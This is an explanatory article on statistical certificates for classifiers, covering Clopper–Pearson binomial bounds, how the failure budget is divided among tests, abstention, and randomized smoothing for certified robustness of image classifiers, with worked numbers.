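# Statistical certificates for classifier properties: dividing the failure probability among binomial tests, and abstaining when the evidence is too weak

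## How samples, a failure budget and abstention make a certificate

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by species, loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", or a chatbot's replies into "harmful" and "harmless". People who rely on a classifier often need to know whether a small change to a photograph changes its label, whether the program treats two groups of applicants alike, or how often it is wrong when it answers. A single output isn't enough to determine any of these properties. For a large neural network, we usually can't compute them exactly either, because there are too many possible inputs and outputs to check.

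A *certificate* is a statement about a classifier that a procedure issues from random samples. The procedure issues a false statement with at most a stated probability δ, called the *failure budget*. A budget of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the samples are too weak to support the statement, the procedure *abstains*, meaning it issues no certificate.

Many papers write α for the failure budget, and others write α for the *target error rate*, the upper limit that a certificate places on the error rate. Here δ is the budget and r* is the target error rate, whatever letter a source uses.

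### A property as an unknown probability

To test a property by sampling, we must first state it as a claim about a probability p. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues do this for a chatbot in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They fix one prompt and a maximum reply length. The model picks each word or word fragment at random from a distribution, so the same prompt yields different replies on different runs. A judge (a list of forbidden words, a second classifier or a human moderator) labels each reply harmful or harmless, and p is the probability of a harmful label.

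This p is a definite number, but to compute it one would have to add up the probabilities of all the harmful replies, and the number of possible replies is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the reply length. Running the prompt n times and counting is easy. (Note that p depends on the judge. If the judge misses a kind of harm, a certificate about p misses it too, however many samples stand behind it.)

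Other properties go through the same translation. "The accepted answers are rarely wrong" becomes "the probability that an accepted answer is wrong is at most r*". Each trial has two outcomes, success or failure, every trial has the same success probability p, and the trials are independent. The number of successes in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

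where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose the claim is that p, now the probability of a good outcome, is at least 0.99. A *binomial test* begins by supposing that the claim is false. If p were below 0.99, how probable would a result at least as good as the observed one be? That probability is largest when p sits right at the edge, so the test computes it there:

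p-value = P(Bin(n, 0.99) ≥ k)

Here Bin(n, 0.99) is the number of successes in n trials with success probability 0.99, and k is the number observed. If the p-value is at most δ, the test rejects the supposition (the *null hypothesis*) and the claim passes.

Nothing is special about 0.99. One can run the same test against every candidate value between 0 and 1, and the candidates that survive form an interval. Its lower end L is the *Clopper–Pearson lower bound*, after Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published the method in 1934. When at least one trial succeeds, L is the solution of

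P(Bin(n, L) ≥ k) = δ

and when none succeeds, L is 0. An upper bound comes from the other tail in the same way. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, prove the step that makes the inversion work. They treat the probability of seeing at most E errors in n trials as a function of the true error rate. In its derivative all the terms cancel except one, and that one is negative. The probability therefore falls steadily and crosses δ exactly once. It follows that the test and the bound can never disagree: the upper bound on the error rate lies at or below r* exactly when the binomial test at r* rejects.

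L exceeds the true p with probability at most δ, because it can do so only if the test of p itself rejects. That test rejects only when the count k is so high that P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) ≤ δ. Let k* be the smallest such count. Then L can exceed p only if there are at least k* successes. The probability of that is P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k*), which is at most δ by the definition of k*.

The case with no failures has a closed form that is worth remembering. If all n trials succeed, the equation for L shrinks to Lⁿ = δ, so

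L = δ^(1/n)

With δ = 0.05, 100 trials without a failure give a lower bound of 0.970 on p. Showing that p ≥ 0.99 requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so at least 299 trials without a failure are needed. Showing that p ≥ 0.999 takes 2,995. Failures increase the number of trials needed, so showing that p ≥ 0.99 takes 473 trials with one failure and 628 with two.

Many software packages return a two-sided interval by default, with δ/2 in each tail, and Nazeri and colleagues write it the same way. Half of δ then goes to the upper end, so someone who needs only the lower end needs 368 clean trials instead of 299.

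A sample with no failures can show that failures are rare, but not whether they are possible. Nazeri and colleagues give an example with a failure budget of 0.01. When the model's randomness was set low, they observed no harmful replies, so the lower bound on the probability of harm was zero. At a higher setting, four harmful replies appeared and the lower bound rose above zero in jumps.

The Clopper–Pearson interval's real chance of giving a false certificate is often well below the advertised δ, so calling the interval "exact", as people sometimes do, is a little misleading. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that n trials have only n + 1 possible results and therefore only n + 1 possible bounds, so the chance of error can equal δ for only a few values of p and is smaller for the rest. With 100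 trials and δ = 0.001, for example, the lower bound can never exceed about 0.93, so it is never too high if the true p is 0.95. Still, no non-random interval is shorter.

The stated confidence describes the procedure before any samples are drawn. As Voráček stresses, it guarantees nothing about an individual result afterwards, because the statement in an issued certificate is either true or false. The confidence also depends on fixing the claim and the number of trials in advance. A person who draws 299 samples, fails, and then draws more has already used up the failure budget. Methods that permit stopping when the data look good need different bounds.

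### One budget for several tests

Most useful certificates rest on several tests. Suppose a company runs a content filter in ten languages and wants to publish a list of those in which the filter is right at least 99% of the time. It tests each language with δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence in each entry but not in the whole list. If the filter falls just short of 99% in all ten languages, each test has about a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. With independent samples, the chance that all ten tests avoid this mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company has about a 40% chance of publishing at least one false entry.

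Statisticians call this 40% the *family-wise error rate*: the probability that at least one test in a set wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis. The standard way to control it is the *union bound*. For any events A₁, ..., Aₘ,

P(at least one of them happens) ≤ P(A₁) + ... + P(Aₘ)

To prove the bound, let N be the number of events that happen. N is at least 1 if any event happens and 0 otherwise, so the probability that at least one happens is at most the average value of N, which is the sum of the separate probabilities.

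The bound does not require the tests to be independent, because the expected number of errors is the sum of the tests' error probabilities however the errors are related. Suppose ten tests each have a 5% error rate. If no two ever err on the same occasion, the family-wise error rate is 50%, the sum of the ten rates. If they err independently, it is about 40%, and if they always err together, it is 5%. A company that does not know how the errors are related can rely only on the 50% figure.

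The remedy is to give the tests shares of the budget, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, that add up to at most δ. Gieach of m tests an equal share, δ/m, is called the *Bonferroni correction*. In the example, each language gets 0.005, and the whole list has no false entries with probability at least 95%.

Tests may share samples, because the union bound holds even when the tests are dependent. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of language models that decline to answer when unsure, fixes M uncertainty thresholds in advance. It then uses the same set of labelled examples to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate at each threshold, with a failure probability of δ/M for each bound. The M bounds are heavily dependent, since an answer that clears a strict threshold also clears every looser one, but they still all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This simultaneous guarantee makes it valid to look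 at all the bounds and then pick the most permissive threshold that passes.

The tests can also be of different kinds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives δ/2 to a guarantee on the errors of a system's answers and δ/2 to an estimate of the model's average risk, which uses a different inequality (Hoeffding's). The shares of δ can be unequal too. Priye and colleagues, who certify a classifier separately for each of several groups of inputs, allow any allocation chosen before the certification sample arrives. In their simulations, an allocation that used the true error rates raised the fraction of traffic under a certificate by an average of 3.8 percentage points over equal shares, while one based on a single noisy planning sample raised it by 1.1.

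#### What division costs

Ten tests, a tenth of the budget each: one might fear that every test now needs ten times the samples, 2,990 clean trials instead of 299. It needs 528. With m tests, no failures and equal shares, the condition 0.99ⁿ ≤ δ/m gives

n ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/0.99)

so the number of tests enters only through its logarithm. Each tenfold increase in m adds about 229 trials per test.

| Number of tests | Share of δ = 0.05 | Clean trials per test to show p ≥ 0.99 |
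|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 528 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 1,673 |

The last column is also the total number of samples if the tests share them. If each test needs its own samples, as with the ten languages, the total is ten times 528, or 5,280.

Replacing the union bound with an exact correction would save almost nothing if the tests are independent. With ten such tests, each one's exact share of the failure budget is 0.00512 instead of 0.005, which reduces the requirement from 528 trials to 525. The union bound is wasteful mainly when the tests tend to err together.

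The number of examples needed per group also grows slowly with the number of groups when the sample may contain some errors. Priye and colleagues consider a classifier with a true error rate of 5%, a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05. For an 80% chance of passing, each group needs 179 examples with 1 group, 287 with 5, 450 with 50 and 600 with 500. A thin margin between the true and target error rates increases the requirement far more. With 50 groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases it from 450 to 13,407 examples per group.

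#### When division is unnecessary, and when it is too strict

Dividing the failure budget δ matters when a procedure may report some claims and drop others, or when it picks a claim after seeing the results. A procedure that fixes all its claims beforehand and issues one joint certificate only if *every* test passes can give each test the whole of δ. If the joint claim is false, at least one of its claims is false, and a false certificate can be issued only if the test of that claim wrongly passes. The probability of this is at most the largest share of the budget given to any test. Dividing δ is still valid here, but it uses more samples than necessary.

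In other situations, there are so many certificates that a few false ones do little harm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each image in a test set with its own failure budget of 0.001. Over 10,000 images, that permits ten false certificates on average. The union bound on the probability of any false certificate is also 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, so they bound the *number* of false certificates instead. For 500 images, their formula gives a 95% confidence lower bound on the share that truly has the property that is only about 0.6 percentage points below the share that received a certificate.

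### Why silence is never false

All these procedures abstain when a test fails, and a general proof shows that this does not invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose a procedure tests claims 1 to m with shares δ₁, ..., δₘ that add up to at most δ, and certifies only the claims whose tests pass. A false certificate must contain at least one false claim whose test rejected a true null hypothesis. For each false claim j, that error has probability at most δⱼ, so by the union bound the probability of issuing a false certificate is at most δ. Abstaining cannot produce a false certificate, because it produces no certificate at all. One may therefore add further grounds for abstaining, such as a time limit, a second check or an engineer's doubts, without weakening the guarantee.

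The PREDICT procedure from Cohen and colleagues is an example. It estimates the output of a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the class that a base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Nobody can compute that class exactly, so PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and tests whether the split between the two most frequent classes is consistent with fair coin flips. If the p-value is at most δ, PREDICT returns the top class, and otherwise it abstains. It returns a wrong class only if the top class in the sample is wrong and it doesn't abstain. Given a wrong top class, the probability of not abstaining is at most δ, so the overall probability of returning a wrong class is also at most δ.

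The guarantee puts no limit on how often the procedure abstains, so a procedure that never issues a certificate satisfies it for every δ but is useless. We therefore also want to know the *issue rate*, the probability over the random samples that the procedure issues a certificate. Priye and colleagues call this availability and compute it from the same binomial formula. They find the largest number of errors that still passes, then calculate the probability of at most that many errors at the true error rate.

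The plan with 299 trials issues a certificate that p ≥ 0.99 only if every trial succeeds. If the true p is 0.999, this happens with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. If p is 0.995, the failure rate is only half the permitted 1%, but the procedure issues the certificate just 22% of the time. An abstention is therefore very weak evidence that the property fails.

A filter with p = 0.999 has a 59% chance of completing 528 trials without a failure, but only about a 0.5% chance of doing so for all ten languages. The logarithm in the table therefore somewhat understates the number of trials needed, because it counts the trials that suffice if none fail. Drawing more trials allows each test to tolerate a few failures. With 1,500 trials per language, each test at share 0.005 passes with up to five failures, and a filter with p = 0.999 gets its complete list at least 95% of the time.

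How often a certificate is issued varies a good deal in practice. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a failure budget of 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker can make abstention much more common by altering an image so that the leading class gets just over half of the noisy copies and the runner-up just under half. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, and the attacker cannot easily make PREDICT return a different one, but PREDICT now abstains most of the time.

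The budget δ bounds the probability that a certificate is *both issued and false*, so every abstention counts as a success. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) makes this explicit by setting the error of an empty certificate to zero. It also shows that when the issue rate is low, the fraction of issued certificates that are false can be far larger than δ.

### Two kinds of abstention

So far, "abstain" has meant that the certification procedure makes no statement about a classifier. Classifiers can also abstain. A *selective classifier* answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise returns "no decision". It does this on particular inputs and continues to do so after certification has ended. More samples make the certification procedure abstain less but don't change the classifier's behavior.

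The two kinds of abstention are easy to confuse because they can look identical to a user. When PREDICT returns no answer, the smoothed classifier has a definite answer that PREDICT could not establish from its samples, but a user might think the classifier was undecided. In the system of Priye and colleagues, one kind turns into the other, because the deployed classifier gives no answers for a group of inputs that is never certified.

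A classifier may also have to abstain on some inputs, however much data is available. Suppose a model would be wrong on 30% of all inputs, and the certificate must guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on the inputs the model answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* derives the minimum share of inputs the model must refuse. If the model answers a fraction q of inputs, its errors there make up at most 0.10 · q of all inputs, and the errors it would have made on refused inputs make up at most 1 − q, so 0.30 ≤ 0.10 · q + (1 − q). Therefore q is below 78%, and the model must refuse at least 22% of inputs, even if it would have been wrong on every input it refuses.

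When a classifier can return "no decision", the binomial test needs a rule for counting that output. Suppose a classifier is run on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs and gives 950 favourable decisions, 20 unfavourable ones and no decision on the other 30. We want to know how large the favourable rate is, with δ = 0.05.

One option is to count the 30 as failures. The sample then has 950 successes in 1,000 trials, which gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 93.7% on the probability that a random input receives a favourable decision. The bound remains valid if someone later resolves the undecided cases, because that can only add favourable decisions.

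The other option is to drop the 30, which leaves 950 successes in 970 trials and a lower bound of 97.0%. This is a valid bound on the favourable rate among inputs that receive a decision, but not among all inputs, where the observed rate is only 95%. A proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows why. It classifies each output as rejected, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong, and holds the number of accepted outputs fixed. Given that number, the count of wrong accepted outputs is again binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies without change. But the probability in that binomial is *conditional*, because it is the error rate among accepted outputs only.

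With 30 undecided outputs, the two figures differ by about three percentage points. With 950, they differ by about 90 points. A classifier that answers 50 inputs out of 1,000, all favourably, has a conditional lower bound of 94.2%, but the lower bound on its favourable rate over all inputs is about 4%.

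## One prediction: certifying robustness to small changes of the input

A neural network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a human, because someone has slightly changed the pixels to fool it. Researchers call such a copy an *adversarial example*. Many defences against adversarial examples seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack, since failing to find an adversarial example doesn't show that none exists. A robustness certificate is the stronger claim that no change below a given size alters the prediction.

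For small networks, software can determine exactly whether a small change to the input can alter the prediction, by solving a large system of constraints. In 2019 these exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, which is far too small for ImageNet. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this size limit by certifying the smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, with a proof borrowed from research on data privacy, and Bai Li and colleagues then strengthened the guarantee. Both guarantees still understated how robust the smoothed classifier is. Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee and provided PREDICT and CERTIFY, the two algorithms that later work builds on.

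### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the network that serves as base classifier, g its smoothed version, and x an image, written as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent for every value:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

An attacker adds a fixed change d instead of noise. We measure its size by the Euclidean length ‖d‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (from black to white), 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Noise with σ = 0.5 is much larger, because it typically changes every pixel by about a hundred levels.

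Now let p be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy of x, and suppose p is above 1/2. The theorem guarantees that g returns the same class on x + d for every change d with

‖d‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the noisy copies therefore has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

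The proof is short when there are only two classes. Fix a change d. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + d form an identical cloud centred a distance ‖d‖ away. All we know about f is that it gives the top class on a fraction p of the first cloud. Among all f that fit this fact, we want the one that gives the top class least often on the second cloud.

Such an f must give the other class on a fraction 1 − p of the first cloud, and it does most damage by giving it where points are much more common in the second cloud than in the first. For two normal clouds, the ratio of the densities grows steadily in the direction of d. The worst f therefore cuts space with a flat boundary at right angles to d. It gives the top class on the near side and the other class on the far side. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful statistical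 test.)

For the near side to hold a fraction p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre by ‖d‖ towards it leaves the top class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ)

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖d‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In other words, the answer is safe until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary.

The same construction shows that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer change, some f with the same p has a smoothed answer that flips. But a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which f gives class −1 on a middle interval and class 1 everywhere else. If the interval contains just under half of the noise's probability even when the noise is centred on it, g returns class 1 everywhere, so no change to the input can alter its answer. At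 the middle of the interval, however, p is barely above 1/2, so the certified radius is close to zero.

The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to a network of any size. But a network trained only on clean images will usually classify noisy ones poorly, and then p is small or the top class is wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images.

### PREDICT: which class does the smoothed classifier return?

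PREDICT returns a class only if the counts of the two most frequent classes among the n noisy copies, n_A and n_B, are so uneven that fair coin tosses would be unlikely to produce them. The test computes the two-sided p-value of n_A heads in n_A + n_B tosses and compares it with δ.

If the two classes were equally likely under noise, each copy that landed in one of them would be like a fair coin toss between the two. The test ignores copies that landed elsewhere because they don't help determine which of the two is more likely. It is two-sided because either class could have led by luck. Kenneth Hung and William Fithian proved in 2019 that the test remains valid even though PREDICT picks the pair after seeing the counts.

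With two classes, n = 100 and δ = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class if the copies split 67 to 33 (p-value 0.0009) but abstains if they split 66 to 34 (p-value 0.0018). The majority class needs about 55% of the copies when n = 1,000 and about 52% when n = 10,000.

The earlier abstention rates for ImageNet came from a run with σ = 0.25. The full results also separate answers that match the photograph's true label from answers that do not:

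| Noisy copies n | Correct label | Incorrect label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

An abstention rate of 12% is 120 times the budget of 0.001, but it doesn't violate the guarantee, because δ limits only wrong answers. "Wrong" also has a narrow meaning here. PREDICT errs when its answer differs from g(x), and g itself may be mistaken about the photograph. With 10,000 copies, 30% of the images got an incorrect label, yet to two decimal places no answer differed from g's. (Cohen and colleagues took the top class among 100,000 copies as a stand-in for g.)

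In this experiment, reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 lowered the share of correct answers by 4 percentage points and the share of incorrect answers by 7, so most of the extra abstentions were on images that g would have mislabelled. It also cut the time per image from 15 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

### CERTIFY: from counts to a radius

A radius requires a lower bound on p, which takes more samples than identifying the top class does. CERTIFY works in two stages:

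1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Run f on n *fresh* noisy copies and count the number k that get the guessed class.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound L from k and n, using the whole budget δ.
4. If L > 1/2, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues use n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, and Voráček describes the last two values as standard practice. (The published code calls a library routine that returns a two-sided interval, and passes it 2δ so that the lower end gets all of δ.)

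Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 88 of the first 100 copies of a photograph "heron", so the guess is "heron". Among 100,000 fresh copies, f labels 90,000 "heron", a share of 0.900, which gives a lower bound of L = 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the radius is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.632. If we knew that p was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.641, so sampling error reduces it by only 0.009. With 900 herons in 1,000 copies, L would fall to about 0.868 and the radius to 0.56.

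#### Why the second batch must be fresh

CERTIFY chooses the class from a small batch of runs and bounds its probability using a separate, large batch, because the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a class fixed before the counts come in. Using the large batch for both steps would save a few runs, but a class chosen for having the highest count tends to have a count that is too high for its true probability.

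As an extreme case, suppose 1,000 classes are equally likely under noise, so each has p = 0.001, and we draw 1,000 copies. Each class appears once on average. If a class appears six or more times, its lower bound at δ = 0.001 is above its true probability. This almost never happens for a class named in advance, but it happens for the most frequent class in about 44% of runs, even though the bound's advertised failure rate is 0.1%.

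The effect on CERTIFY would be much smaller, because it issues a certificate only when L is above 1/2, and at most two classes can have probabilities close to 1/2. The worst case is a near tie, in which either class may lead by chance, and the probability of a false certificate then rises to about 2δ. Using fresh samples removes this problem and adds only 100 runs to the 100,000 already needed.

#### What happens when the guess is wrong

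The guess needs no guarantee, so it takes no share of δ. Two classes can't both have a probability above 1/2, so a wrongly guessed class has a true probability of at most 1/2. CERTIFY can certify that class only if L exceeds 1/2 and therefore the class's true probability, which happens with probability at most δ. Otherwise it abstains. If the guess is right, the returned radius can be too large only if L exceeds p, which also happens with probability at most δ.

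After a bad guess, CERTIFY therefore almost always abstains and very rarely gives a false answer. For example, if the classifier assigns 60% of noisy copies to one class and 40% to its only rival, the wrong class will be the more common one in a sample of 100 copies about 2% of the time. CERTIFY will then almost certainly abstain on an image that it could have certified.

### Bounding the rival classes

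With more than two classes, the theorem has a more general form:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the top class and p_B that of its strongest rival. CERTIFY never estimates p_B. It assumes that a single rival gets everything the top class does not, and sets p_B to 1 − L. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − L) = −Φ⁻¹(L), the formula shrinks to σΦ⁻¹(L). This step spends no extra budget: whenever L is a valid lower bound on p_A, 1 − L is automatically a valid upper bound on every rival.

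The alternative is to estimate the probabilities of the other classes too. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) compares the two approaches. Some earlier methods bound the probability of every class and combine the bounds with a union bound, which makes each bound looser as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with δ = 0.001 each class's bound would be allowed a failure probability of one in a million.

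Measuring the rivals can still produce a certificate where CERTIFY would abstain. Suppose the top class wins 45% of 100,000 copies and eleven rivals win 5% each. CERTIFY abstains because 45% is not a majority, even though the top class is far ahead. If each class's bound is allowed a failure probability of one in a million, the lower bound on the top class is about 44.3%, the upper bound on each rival is about 5.3%, and the radius is 0.73σ. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler rule because they found that the leftover probability usually goes to one runner-up, and measuring it then adds little.

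Papers disagree somewhat on how to divide the budget when the rivals are measured. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, give each of c classes δ/c and fault earlier work, including Voráček's, for using δ/2. The union bound does require δ/c if the intervals for *all* classes must hold at once. But when the top class comes from a separate batch, as it does in CERTIFY, the radius requires only two bounds to hold, the lower bound on the guessed class and the upper bound on the rival that is truly strongest. We don't know which rival that is, but the largest of the upper bounds is at least as large as that rival's own, so two shares of δ/2 suffice. If the top class comes from the same counts, this argument fails for the reason given above. The choice hardly matters in the example with eleven rivals, where the radius is 0.74σ with δ/2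 and 0.73σ with δ/1,000.

Delattre and colleagues group classes so that the failure probability is divided among fewer bounds. A first batch of samples sorts the classes into the top class, the runner-up and a pool of all the others. If the pool outweighs the runner-up, the algorithm takes large classes out of the pool. An upper bound on the whole pool also bounds every class in it, so the failure probability is divided by the number of groups rather than the number of classes. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) first tests whether a runner-up stands out. If one does, it bounds the top two classes from fresh samples. Otherwise, it uses CERTIFY's rule.

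#### When the noise has few possible values

By removing the estimation step, Levine and Feizi show how much of a drawback it can be. Their attacker may change a small square patch of the image, as a sticker on a road sign would. The base classifier sees only one vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and has only 32 possible strips. They therefore run the classifier on every strip and count the votes exactly, with no sampling and so no failure probability δ. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 of the strips that are 4 pixels wide. It can take at most 8 votes from the leading class and give at most 8 to a rival, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes.

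On CIFAR-10, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified rose from 50.4% with random strips to 57.4% with exact counts. Exact counting also lets the base classifier abstain on a strip that contains no useful information. CERTIFY would count an abstention as a vote for the rival, because it counts everything except votes for the top class that way. On handwritten digits, where many strips are entirely black, letting the base classifier abstain or vote for several classes raised the certified share from 22.2% to 53.2%.

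### The ceiling on the radius

Even if f gives the same class on every noisy copy, n copies can only show that p ≥ δ^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(δ^(1/n))

For δ = 0.001 this gives:

| Noisy copies n | Largest possible L | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
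| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The last tenfold increase in the number of copies raises the largest radius that can be certified by only about half a σ. Adding more noise raises it much faster, but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs at three noise levels. The table gives the *certified accuracy* at each radius r, which is the share of images for which CERTIFY returned the correct class with a radius of at least r.

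| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

The ceiling explains the sudden zeros. With σ = 0.5, 29% of the images have a certified radius of at least 1.5 and none has one of 2.0, because no image could get more than 1.91 from 100,000 copies. Some of them may well be robust at 2.0. (A later section describes tighter intervals and ways to choose the number of copies as one goes.)

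Higher-resolution images can be certified to a larger radius. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the σ, which doubles its certified radius.

Smoothing lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks the classifier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust and Accurate* that a smoothed network with σ = 0.5 labels 57.2% of ImageNet images correctly, while a larger network without smoothing reaches 83.4%. By then, better training had raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from the 37% in the table to 42.2%, but had barely changed ordinary accuracy.

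### How an attacker can force an abstention

Within the certified radius, the theorem guarantees only that the classifier assigns the top class to more than half of the noisy copies. PREDICT may require well over half to return a class instead of abstaining.

In the heron example, σ = 0.5, L = 0.897 and the radius is 0.632. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.6, the heron's share falls to Φ(1.265 − 1.2), or about 52.6%, in the worst case the theorem allows. The smoothed classifier still returns "heron". But with 100 copies and only two classes, PREDICT returns "heron" only if at least 67 copies are classified that way, so it abstains on more than 99% of its runs. With 10,000 copies, it would abstain on about 3%.

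The certificate is true throughout, yet an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working (say, to get an image past a filter that ignores abstentions) has succeeded. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a comfortable margin. If we require it to keep at least 80% of the copies, the same argument gives

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(0.8))

which is 0.21 for the heron. Within that distance, PREDICT answers almost every time even with 100 copies. The operator has to give up two-thirds of the radius to get this.

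### From single images to a test set

Certified accuracies like those in the table combine many certificates, a few of which may be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore call these accuracies "approximate" and correct them with the bound mentioned earlier on the number of false certificates.

Let m be the number of test images and Y the number for which CERTIFY returned the correct class with a radius of at least r. Some of the m images are bad, meaning that g is in fact wrong or not robust at r. Each bad image gets into Y by mistake with probability at most δ, independently of the others. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most δm, and Bernstein's inequality (a bound on how far a sum of independent variables strays above its mean) limits the excess. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on the test set is at least

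(1/(1 − δ)) · ( Y/m − δ − √(2δ(1 − δ) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) )

For Y/m = 49%, m = 500 and δ = ρ = 0.001, this is 48.0%. The correction is small because δ is small, and Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their main results.

This bound applies only to those 500 images. A claim about new photographs must also allow for the choice of test images. If the images are a random sample, Y is binomial with some success probability q, and the true certified accuracy in the population is at least (q − δ)/(1 − δ). For 245 successes in 500, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on q at 95% confidence is about 45%, four points below the observed 49%. Allowing for false certificates through δ lowers the bound by less than a further tenth of a percentage point.

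Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so a procedure can't raise its score by abstaining. This makes certified accuracy awkward to compare with other measures. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds that the share of predictions that survive actual attacks exceeds the certified accuracy by up to 30 points, and attributes the gap to the Clopper–Pearson bound with only 200 samples. The bound can explain only part of the gap, because the survival rate leaves out every input that the classifier got wrong before the attack, whereas certified accuracy counts both those inputs and abstentions as failures. The attacks were also designed against a substitute model, so stronger attacks may exist.

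### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have applied smoothing well beyond photographs. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for poisoned training data, models trained jointly by many parties, teams of learning agents, and rotated or shifted images.

The original formula is also still in use. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, apply it to perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints that online platforms use to recognise re-uploads of known harmful images. Their classifier has two classes, "match" and "non-match", so the problem of rival classes does not arise. They certify that no change of length below about 0.3 can turn a match into a non-match. The certificate does not cover cropping or rotation, which can change many pixels by a large amount, and they test those separately.

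The main competitor to smoothing is a network whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. This bound gives certificates without sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with billions of parameters, and objects that smoothing issues some false certificates and needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image.

The second objection is more serious. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times faster by replacing part of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as locally linear. Both the number of samples and the quality of that approximation then matter.

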